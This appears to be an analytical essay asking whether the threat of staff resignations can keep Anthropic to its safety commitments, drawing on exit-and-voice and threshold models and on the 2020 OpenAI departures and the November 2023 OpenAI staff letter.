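# Whether the threat of staff resignations can hold Anthropic to its safety commitments

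## How a threat to resign can constrain a company

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from those models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. If its leaders wanted to break a promise in it, could the fear of losing researchers stop them?

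Anthropic routinely rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When it announced the third version in February, Anthropic (2026) called the RSP a "voluntary framework", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Much of this may be honest maintenance of a policy on a fast-moving subject, but some changes are more fundamental. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February version dropped the promise to pause if required safeguards were not ready. The critic Nathan Calvin includes this change among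 his complaints, which the blogger thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Researchers who object can leave, but much of what they would give up is equity. Employees come to own their granted shares on a vesting schedule. Anyone who leaves forfeits their unvested shares, which means all of them if they leave before the vesting cliff, a minimum period of service. In a tender offer, an organised sale, staff of a private company may sell shares to investors or to the company at a set price. After a stock market listing, a lock-up bars insiders from selling for a period.

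### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms usually used for this problem come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from inside by argument, petition or collective refusal, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people arguing when they could leave. It delays exit, which gives voice time to work, but voice is effective partly because the person speaking might eventually leave.

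Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman started from the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though trucks competed for their freight. The shippers with most reason to complain had switched to trucks, and the state covered the railways' losses, so managers felt no pressure from complaints or lost revenue. He concluded from such cases that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, which weakens voice among those who remain. At an AI company, the first safety researchers to resign are probably the ones who would have argued hardest for safety if they had stayed.

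Leaving an organization also doesn't always free people from its effects. Hirschman observed that a parent who moves a child out of a bad public school still has to live in a community that the school helps to shape. A researcher who thinks that a model could cause a catastrophe is in a worse position, because changing employers gives no protection from it. That is a respectable reason to stay and argue. But Hirschman also described officials in Washington who doubted the Vietnam War, kept their posts, and came to be treated by their colleagues as the house dissenters. Their objections became easy to discount because everyone knew what they would say and that they would not resign over it.

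### The leaders' calculation

The threat of resignations can deter a company's leaders from breaking a commitment only if they have it in mind while they are deciding. A resignation over a breach comes too late to deter that breach, and reversing course does not bring the employee back unless they offer to return. Past resignations affect later decisions mainly as evidence. They make it easier to believe that more people will leave over the next broken promise, but they also remove the staff most likely to do so.

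Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turns Hirschman's argument into a game with this structure. Exit is costly, and the leaders of an organisation may be able to prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is costly too, but it gives members a share of the surplus that comes from avoiding exit. For comparing cases a cruder version will do. Leaders keep a commitment if

p × C > G,

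where p is the chance of a walkout as they judge it, C is the damage that a walkout would do, and G is the gain from breaking the commitment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a walkout would cost the company $20 billion in delayed models, lost customers and a lower valuation, and that breaking the commitment would bring in $5 billion. Leaders who weigh only expected money would keep the commitment if the chance of a walkout exceeded 5/20, or 25%. At 30%, the expected loss is $6 billion, which is more than the gain, but at 20% it is only $4 billion. If the company came to depend less on these researchers, so that a walkout would cost $8 billion, the chance would have to exceed 62.5%. If the cost fell below $5 billion, even a certain walkout would not deter the leaders.

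Strictly, p should be how much the breach would *raise* the chance of a walkout. Researchers often leave AI companies for ordinary reasons, and keeping a promise does not prevent those departures.

G can change quickly because much of it is time. Anthropic recently delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January for its next system. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step to raise safety standards, so it isn't evidence of staff pressure. But it gives some idea of how much a company can lose by waiting when a rival is close behind, and keeping the same commitment may mean giving up far more one year than it did the year before.

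Leaders may also be able to break a commitment in stages. In the same example, a walkout costs the company $20 billion and breaking the commitment gains it $5 billion. If one open breach has a 40% chance of causing a walkout, the expected loss is $8 billion, so leaders keep the commitment. But if they split the breach into five small revisions, each worth $1 billion and carrying a 4% chance of a walkout, the expected loss from each is $0.8 billion. Each revision is then profitable in expectation, and the chance that any of the five causes a walkout is only about 18%. Vague wording has a similar effect, because staff who cannot agree that a breach has happened are unlikely to leave over it together.

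Changes to Anthropic's written commitments are fairly easy to follow. The company posts earlier versions of the RSP with marked-up comparisons, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page archives safety goals that it has since completed or "meaningfully modified". Its conduct is harder to observe. Outsiders, and perhaps even other teams at the company, may be unable to tell whether a particular training run went ahead without the promised safeguards.

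Leaders may be more principled than this calculation implies. If they believe in a commitment, they will see little or no gain in breaking it, and nobody will need to threaten them. The inequality matters for commitments they would rather drop.

### The employee's calculation

An employee who thinks the company has broken its word weighs their moral objection to staying, and whatever good leaving would do, against the equity and influence they would lose. They leave if the first two outweigh the last two. Nobody can put a dollar value on all four, but it is often possible to tell whether a given change makes leaving more or less likely.

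A tender offer makes leaving easier, because a researcher who has sold some shares can live without the next salary. But the rise in value that makes the offer generous also makes unvested shares worth more, and researchers lose those if they leave. Staff can therefore become rich and still have a strong financial reason to stay. A lock-up adds a less obvious cost to resigning. People who resign during one generally keep their vested shares but cannot yet sell them, so they bear part of any loss in value that their walkout causes. If the company is worth $400 billion and the walkout reduces that by $20 billion, a researcher with $10 million in locked-up shares loses $500,000.

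The people on whom the threat depends are also those most reluctant to lose their influence by leaving. A safety researcher who believes their work makes the next model less dangerous has more reason to stay the more they distrust the company. This argument is sometimes right, but it can be made after any breach, however serious, and a researcher who always accepts it cannot credibly threaten to resign.

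Timing weakens the staff's threat. A threat is credible if its target expects the person making it to carry it out after a refusal. A researcher risks little by threatening to resign before a breach, and the threat might prevent it. After the breach, the researcher has to give up the job to carry out the threat, which has already failed at its main purpose. Leaving could still force a reversal, warn the public, or make the next threat easier to believe. Leaders can work this out too, and if they conclude that the staff would complain but stay, their estimate of p will be low even after an angry all-hands meeting.

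### Why people who would leave together may not leave at all

One resignation usually does little good, but fifty in the same week might stop a training run, so each person's decision depends on what the others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is the standard treatment of such decisions. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The paper's main example is a riot, but it lists strikes as another application. Workers watch how many others have committed themselves, because being one of a few strikers is risky, and Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Researchers with large unvested equity grants seem to be in a similar position to the teachers without tenure.

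Granovetter imagined 100 people with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 acts alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the person with threshold 0 acts and nobody joins.

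If F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) is the share that has acted by time t, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group, it stops after 1% have acted, even though 99 of the 100 people have the same preferences as before.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how much the staff minded a broken promise. If one researcher out of 100 resigns, the other 99 may have been nearly ready to follow. Even when almost everybody signs a protest, many of the signatures may come from people who would never have been among the first to sign.

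A one-person gap may not stop the chain, though. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective result less sensitive to such gaps. For example, if someone with threshold 2 happens to act after seeing only one other person act, the chain resumes. But gaps are more likely with resignations than with riots, because resignations are harder to recognise as protest. Everyone in a square can see a broken window, whereas people leave companies quietly, for mixed reasons, and sometimes under a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company. Their colleagues may not recognise the protest and so cannot respond to it.

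A conditional pledge ("I leave if N others do") addresses this problem directly. Each of the 100 people in the altered group, where only one person acted, could privately give their threshold to a lawyer they all trust. The lawyer would then look for the largest group in which every member's condition is met. That group is all 100, since even the most cautious person asked only that 99 others leave. Their preferences and the gap in their thresholds are unchanged, but nobody has to be the second person to leave. A public letter threatening mass departure, such as the one OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023, can have some of the same effect, because each signature lowers the risk for the next person.

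Pledges also have weaknesses. No one can force a signatory to resign, and somebody has to decide whether the triggering breach has occurred. A pledge with few signatories beyond its threshold is easy to undo. If 52 people each promise to leave provided that 50 others do, leaders need to win back only two of them, with a promotion or a fresh grant of shares, and the other 50 are free to stay. A pledge that leaders do not know about may coordinate a walkout, but it cannot deter the breach. Publishing the number of signatories but not their names looks like the best compromise, if leaders believe the number.

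### Six conditions of leverage

The two calculations and the coordination problem imply six conditions for an exit threat to work. The first determines C, and the other five affect p. Each condition can be partly met, and strength in one can make up for some weakness in another, but the threat will probably fail if any condition is not met at all.

1. The loss hurts the company. Look for delayed models, departing customers, a lower valuation or hurried counter-offers when comparable people left or threatened to. If colleagues, new recruits or AI systems can take over the work within weeks, the condition fails.

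2. Staff can afford to go. This turns on how much unvested equity a leaver would forfeit, how much money they already have in hand, and whether a contract lets the company penalise them for leaving or for speaking about it.

3. The breach is plain. There was a written commitment, specific enough for an informed outsider to say whether a given act broke it, and the staff could see the act. A general feeling that the company has lost its way does not count.

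4. Enough people act together. They make the same demand, or leave for the same stated reason, within days or weeks of one another, and they form a large part of the staff whom the company would struggle to replace. Ten resignations spread over a year for ten reasons do not meet this condition.

5. Leaders expect it in advance. The evidence has to date from before the decision: a letter, a known pledge, an internal poll, or a leader's own remark about who would quit. Surprise at a walkout afterwards is good evidence that the condition failed.

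6. Leavers have somewhere to go. They have job offers, or money to start something of their own, at the time of the threat. It is worth recording where, too, since a move to a less careful rival may hurt the company and still do nothing for the commitment that the staff wanted to protect.

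## The departures from OpenAI that founded Anthropic, 2020 to 2021

Anthropic began with a group resignation. In December 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, told an all-staff video meeting that he and six colleagues were leaving to start an AI organisation focused on safety. OpenAI then cut all seven off from the call, their email and their laptops. This account comes from Kevin Roose's September 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, for which he interviewed more than 150 people. 龙 summarises it at length in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

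The other six co-founders were his sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy; Jack Clark, the policy director; Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had led research on how models improve with scale; Tom Brown, an author of the GPT-3 paper; Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks; and Sam McCandlish, who had worked with Kaplan. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, likewise refers to the two Amodeis and "five other co-founders".

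More people followed early in 2021, among them Amanda Askell and Nicholas Joseph, so the total depends on the cutoff date. OpenAI mentioned "a handful". Exame's *Os dissidentes do ChatGPT* counts nine, and a Wall Street Journal investigation of March 2026, republished by To Vima, counts the siblings and "nearly a dozen" others. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, left OpenAI in the same period but founded a separate research centre.

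### The reasons they gave

The people who left gave the public almost no reasons at the time. OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and his colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The announcement quoted Amodei thanking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and telling coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. These polite statements are weak evidence of how anyone felt because, according to Roose, the two sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

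Amodei was blunter in a 2024 interview that Exame quotes. He called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and advised people to take colleagues they trust and pursue their own vision. He gave Bloomberg a similar explanation, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*, and added that he had not trusted OpenAI's leaders.

Roose traces the distrust to several disputes. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money by selling governments rights to future AGI, which Amodei thought would feed an arms race. OpenAI says it never considered selling AGI to any country. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers and later found a longer list. Exame's *Quem são Dario e Daniela Amodei, os irmãos fundadores da Anthropic* (2026) describes the disagreement more generally, as being about when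 to release models and how to make money from them.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI is the most disputed reason for the departures. Landymore, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, repeats the common story that people left because of Microsoft's money and OpenAI's turn to closed models. Amodei has said it is "false" that his group rebelled against the Microsoft deal. But he did fight for the contract to prevent Microsoft from blocking a promise in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI had promised that if a safer project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

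What happened next is unclear. According to 龙, Altman said that Microsoft had refused the term, and Amodei believed he was lying. In 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, Altman promised to deal with the matter and then left it out. Altman doesn't remember the dispute. The most likely reading is that Amodei objected more to how Altman handled the deal than to corporate money itself, since Anthropic later took investment from Microsoft.

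People on OpenAI's side recall a power struggle. Some managers suspected Amodei of using safety to gain control over decisions, according to 量子位. In private messages reported by Axios and relayed by AInauten's *Scoop*, Altman complained that Amodei had spent years trying to undermine him. The Journal's March investigation also found quarrels over credit. For example, Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him.

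The Journal's November 2026 profile of the Amodei siblings, as summarised in Infobae's *Los hermanos Amodei y la cultura singular* (2026), gives more space to their friendships and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. More than half of Anthropic's founding team lived at some point in the San Francisco house the siblings shared.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Someone who distrusts the leadership has reason both to worry about safety and to want more power. Most of the detail comes from people recalling a bitter split more than five years later, when the two companies were competing to go public.

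### A threat that failed

Amodei had bargained over his departure before. In early 2018 he agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Later, when Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Daniela Amodei offered to step down as its leader rather than let him join. Altman asked her to stay, and after a further argument he and Brockman gave in.

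In late 2020 the demands were much larger. Amodei asked that the safety team be able to stop product releases. To Vima reports that he also insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. The seven had a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a negotiators' term for the best alternative if talks fail. By Roose's account, Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto but hoped the demand would force a compromise. It didn't, and the group hired lawyers to negotiate their exit.

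So they did threaten to leave, and they left when the threat failed. Most of the six conditions of leverage were at least partly in place. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, which suggests that the loss would hurt OpenAI. Altman had heard their terms in advance. The seven had coordinated privately, were ready to leave together, could evidently afford to, and had a plan for their own company.

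The missing condition was a clear breach of a commitment. OpenAI had promised in its written charter to assist a safer project that came close to AGI, but none had, so it had not yet broken that promise. It also hadn't promised anyone a veto over releases. Amodei was asking for new powers, and Altman would have lost much of his control over the company by granting them, so G in the leaders' calculation was very large. Altman would have had to give up much less if the threat had been over one broken promise.

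Ordinary argument sometimes worked better than threatening to resign. In 2020 Altman proposed giving the rapper Kanye West early access to GPT-3. Clark objected and stopped it, apparently without anyone threatening to resign.

The exit terms also weakened the departures as a warning, because the mutual promise of silence made it harder for the remaining staff and the public to learn what the group was protesting. The group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but then could not solicit more for a year. They could also take some internal research documents.

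### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI immediately put Mira Murati, who had led the launch of its first commercial product, in charge of research, product and partnerships. It presented this as a better integration of the three, and made safety a key part of her job. Amodei had wanted a safety team that could overrule the people releasing products, but the new structure put safety under Murati, who was one of those people.

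OpenAI lost experienced safety researchers in the departures, but its safety research continued. Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead work on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend. A year later OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings to follow instructions.

OpenAI released its models more broadly after the departures. It dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 and released ChatGPT to the public a year later. These changes are hard to attribute to the loss of internal critics, because OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, while Amodei was still running research, and it later spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

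The best evidence that the departures had an effect concerns competition. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot helped push OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT within weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) claims more broadly that the generative AI boom might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. Amodei says that Anthropic had a powerful model in the summer of 2022 and held it back because of the risks. If his account and *The Atlantic*'s are both right, holding the model back gained less time than he may have hoped, because the rumours still helped hurry OpenAI.

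### Did leaving make the race safer or faster?

The case for the founders is that they built something OpenAI had refused to let them build. Daniela Amodei, quoted in Jewish News' *Meet the Jewish siblings behind Anthropic*, points out that Anthropic had a safety team long before it had a product. Within a year of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued comparable frameworks. Anthropic also gave safety researchers who later fell out with OpenAI another frontier company to join, which makes a threat to leave OpenAI more credible than it was in 2020.

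Critics reply that the founders added a well-funded competitor to a race they considered dangerous, and took some of OpenAI's most determined internal critics with them. Hirschman found the second problem on the Nigerian railways, where the customers most likely to press for better service switched to road transport instead.

The criticism rests on the doubtful assumption that Anthropic's founders would have slowed OpenAI down by staying. Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2017 he had written the internal paper arguing that models become more intelligent as they get bigger. If he had stayed without a veto, he might well have helped OpenAI build GPT-4 sooner. His group's departure may even have slowed OpenAI for a while by removing people who knew how to scale models.

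But Anthropic now cites the race as a reason to promise less. Landymore reports that when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Kaplan said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's rivals can make the same argument about Anthropic. Present evidence supports the claim that the departures sped up the race somewhat better than the claim that they made it safer. The hurried launch of ChatGPT is evidence that they sped it up, while the evidence that they made it safer is largely policies that companies can rewrite, as Anthropic has done. On either view, those who left had little influence over OpenAI itself, which never granted the veto they had asked for.

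### Founding a rival then and now

The founders planned a laboratory of about 50 people and thought that building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion. In May 2021 they announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had co-written Skype and funded work on existential risk, according to Neuron Makers.

A group leaving Anthropic today could do almost no frontier research with the sum Anthropic raised in its 2021 round. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about $33 million a day, so the 2021 round would last less than four days.

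| | Anthropic in 2021 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $124 million in the first round | $141 billion in total |
| Computing for research and internal use | Within that budget | At least $5.9 billion in six months |
| Long-term purchase commitments and leases | None needed to start | $900.9 billion |

thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the total raised and reports that Anthropic still has $131 billion of it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the commitments, which are mostly for computing, and reports that about half fall due through 2030.

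A new company would not have to match all this, because much of the computing will serve customers. Investors also back famous researchers more generously than they did in 2021. After leaving OpenAI, Murati raised about $2 billion for her company, Thinking Machines Lab, in its first large round in 2025. But $2 billion would cover only about two months of Anthropic's research computing. Employees who resign can still start a company or join an existing rival, but they would struggle to build another frontier developer as the 2020 group did.

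Those commitments also make Anthropic more vulnerable to a walkout. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If a walkout stalled its next model, Anthropic would still owe most of the money for the chips.

Anthropic's seven founders, who together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, planned their own walkout from OpenAI in a private Slack channel. They know that a senior group can leave, recruit its colleagues and raise money, which should make them take a similar threat from their own staff seriously. But they also know that OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after losing all seven of them in one afternoon.

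## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Seven people threatened to leave OpenAI in late 2020 and failed to get what they wanted. When nearly the whole staff threatened to leave in November 2023, the board gave in within two days. But the staff were demanding the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board had dismissed because it no longer trusted him.

A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI at the time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who was one of the directors, later said the board's purpose was to put the company's public mission ahead of profits and investors. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* prints the interview in which she gave her account. Much of the other evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning that mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported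 that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026.

### From the dismissal to the return

According to Toner, two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots as evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his October 2025 testimony that he sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried it would leak. The directors expected Altman to fight back if he heard of their plan, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

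On Friday 17 November the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Brockman resigned that evening and three senior researchers followed him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

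Most of the staff declared their support for Altman on Saturday night by posting hearts on X, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team*. Meanwhile, the directors were considering a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he didn't know which side had proposed it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited by the idea, but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

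On Sunday Altman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit. It offered every OpenAI employee a job there.

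The staff letter appeared on Monday. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed it by that evening, and that the three directors still holding out were prepared to test whether staff would quit. By Wednesday the three directors had agreed to Altman's return. Toner, Sutskever and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley lost their seats on the board. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, kept his, so the staff did not get everything they asked for.

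### The letter and its signatures

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join Microsoft's new unit (Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). Another sentence, quoted by Fortune (2023), sounds firmer: "We will take this step imminently unless all current board members resign." The signatories also demanded two new independent directors and the reinstatement of Altman and Brockman.

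The letter said that signers "may choose to resign", which did not commit anyone to resigning. A signer who stayed could fairly say they had considered leaving and decided against it. The hedge made the letter easier to sign, and it probably weakened the threat only a little, because the board could not tell which of the 747 signers would leave.

Staff signed the letter very quickly. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported more than 500 signatures before noon on Monday, New York time. The letter mentions a new unit that Microsoft had announced at around 3 a.m. that day, so by then the final text had been out for less than nine hours, mostly during the night in San Francisco. Vance, Ludlow and Savov, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, put the count at about 600. The Decoder (2023) relayed employees' posts giving 650 and then 730. The final count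 was 747, or 97% of the company.

Granovetter's threshold model, in which people act once enough others have, fits this growth well. Four people resigned on the Friday without waiting for anybody. The hearts on Saturday showed everyone roughly how many colleagues supported Altman before anyone had to sign anything. Once the letter was out, employees posted the rising total in public, so by Monday morning a person who would sign only if half the company did knew that it had. No public count covers the period from the first signature to the first 500, which would show most about who led and who followed.

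However, an employee may need more colleagues to join them before leaving than before signing. Suppose 300 of the signatories would have left without waiting for others, and the other 447 would have left only after 400 colleagues had gone. All 747 would have signed, but only 300 would have left. The letter would have been the same if all 747 had been ready to leave on Tuesday.

Toward the end, refusing to sign may have been harder than signing. Once 730 people had signed, the 40 who had not were conspicuous, and the company's former chief executive looked likely to return.

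### Why people signed

Keach Hagey, a reporter interviewed in the podcast *Artificial* (2024), gave loyalty to Altman as the main reason employees signed. She said they found him inspiring, thought they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology, and wanted to build it under him. The Friday resignations are the best evidence for this, since they came before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, but only four people resigned that day.

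Hagey's other reason was money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman would come back, but had not yet wired the money. Shontell thought the deal "as good as dead" without him. The sums were large for ordinary employees. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, summarising a Business Insider report, gives typical equity packages of $2 million over four years. Employees would have signed the letter whether they cared only about the share sale or only about Altman, so their signatures don't show which motive they had.

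Staff were also angry that the board would not explain itself, and they complained in the letter that the directors had provided no evidence for their allegations. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the 2026 trial that he "never got clarity" about the allegations, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The commentary *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* argues that the directors had weeks to prepare a clear statement and could have asked the complaining executives to speak on the record. That criticism seems right. While the directors kept quiet, they heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to McCauley's testimony in a deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026).

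One remark by a director made matters worse. The letter alleged that the board had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something to that effect, and even more directly. The remark is defensible as a statement about a nonprofit's purpose, since a mission to benefit humanity doesn't require any particular company to survive. But it was a terrible thing to tell people who feared for their jobs and had not heard what Altman was supposed to have done.

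Toner gives more weight to fear. She says that people inside OpenAI heard of only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company, and that some employees had seen him retaliate against critics. She has an obvious interest in this explanation, but others partly support it. According to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, some staff told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and one of the few who refused, said the same. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* relays his view that the board should have resigned, but that the letter should have required an independent replacement. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his later claim that, shortly before OpenAI fired him, a company lawyer asked what he had been doing during the November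 events.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, had another reason. Although the letter threatened that staff would join Microsoft, she told the jury in 2026 that she signed it because she feared they would end up there without Altman, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety than OpenAI did.

Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the crisis, later answered Toner by pointing out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Their reasons varied so much that the figure is weak evidence of how many trusted him. Loyalty and anger probably got the letter started, and the tender offer left almost nobody with a reason to resist it. Peer pressure best explains how a large majority became 97%. Nobody can separate the effects of these motives more precisely, because money and loyalty both gave employees a reason to make the same demand.

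### How far the conditions of leverage held

A walkout would have hurt OpenAI. Customers were already contacting Anthropic and another rival, Cohere. South China Morning Post reported that private trading in OpenAI's shares, which had valued the company above $100 billion the week before, dried up on the day of the dismissal. Some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. But if Toner believed that the end of the company could serve its mission, the damage from a walkout (C in the leaders' calculation) was much smaller for her than for an investor. This may be why the board held out through Monday against almost the entire staff.

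It is less clear whether the staff could afford to leave. OpenAI's researchers were well paid and could easily find other jobs, but resigning would probably have cost them the share sale. Microsoft had only verbally agreed to match their pay, and some of them doubted that it would. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays Business Insider's finding that current and former staff disliked the idea of working at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. A former employee described the threatened move as a bluff.

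These recollections don't prove that staff would have stayed, because people who have won a dispute can safely call their threat a bluff. Their incentives do suggest that many would have hesitated. But those who rejected Microsoft had other offers. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as a leading pursuer of OpenAI's staff. Benioff promised to match their pay, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to his start-up, Inflection. The board also had to consider a partial walkout. OpenAI would still have been in serious trouble if only a third of the staff, about 250 people, had left and they had included those who knew how to train the next model.

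The letter easily met the condition that enough people act together. Its signatories made the same demand on the same day, and they included Murati and even Sutskever.

The condition of a plain breach was only half met. Everyone could see that the board had fired Altman, and nobody needed technical knowledge to judge it. But the board had used a power it openly held and had not broken a written commitment to the staff. So it seems that a sudden, visible act can unite people even when it breaks no promise.

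The board did not expect the revolt, so the possibility of mass resignations did not deter it from dismissing Altman. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, correcting a Wall Street Journal article that said he expected them to cheer. The threat worked afterwards because the directors could reverse the dismissal and Altman was willing to come back. Some breaches of a safety commitment would be harder to reverse. Although a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, it cannot recall one that thieves have copied because the promised security was missing.

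The staff also had powerful help. Venture capitalists were exploring legal action against the board, and Shontell understood that one venture firm had helped to draft the letter. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) argues that Microsoft forced the board to give in by guaranteeing everyone a job. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership*, 2026). The threat to leave was probably still the most important pressure, since the investors' shares would have been worth little without the staff. But the episode doesn't show that 747 employees without rich allies would have won in two days.

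### What the staff overturned

The directors were arguably doing their job. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit must be faithful to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it. It is much less certain that they dismissed Altman over safety. Toner says that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. In a memo, Sutskever accused him of lying about whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. But Sutskever had heard this from Murati, and he conceded in 2025 that he had known it only second-hand. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded, in Taylor's summary, that it was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

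The board never showed the staff the evidence that might have made safety the issue, so it would be unfair to say that they voted against safety. They did remove three of the four directors who could dismiss the chief executive, just after those directors had tried to do so. Microsoft wanted governance changes that would prevent a repetition. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two, though he described this as making suggestions. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience of safety than the old ones.

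### What would have to differ at Anthropic

If Anthropic's leaders broke a written safety commitment, staff who wanted to make them honour it could easily write a letter like the one in 2023, with one short demand and a list of names that everyone could watch grow. It would be harder to reproduce the circumstances in which OpenAI's staff wrote theirs.

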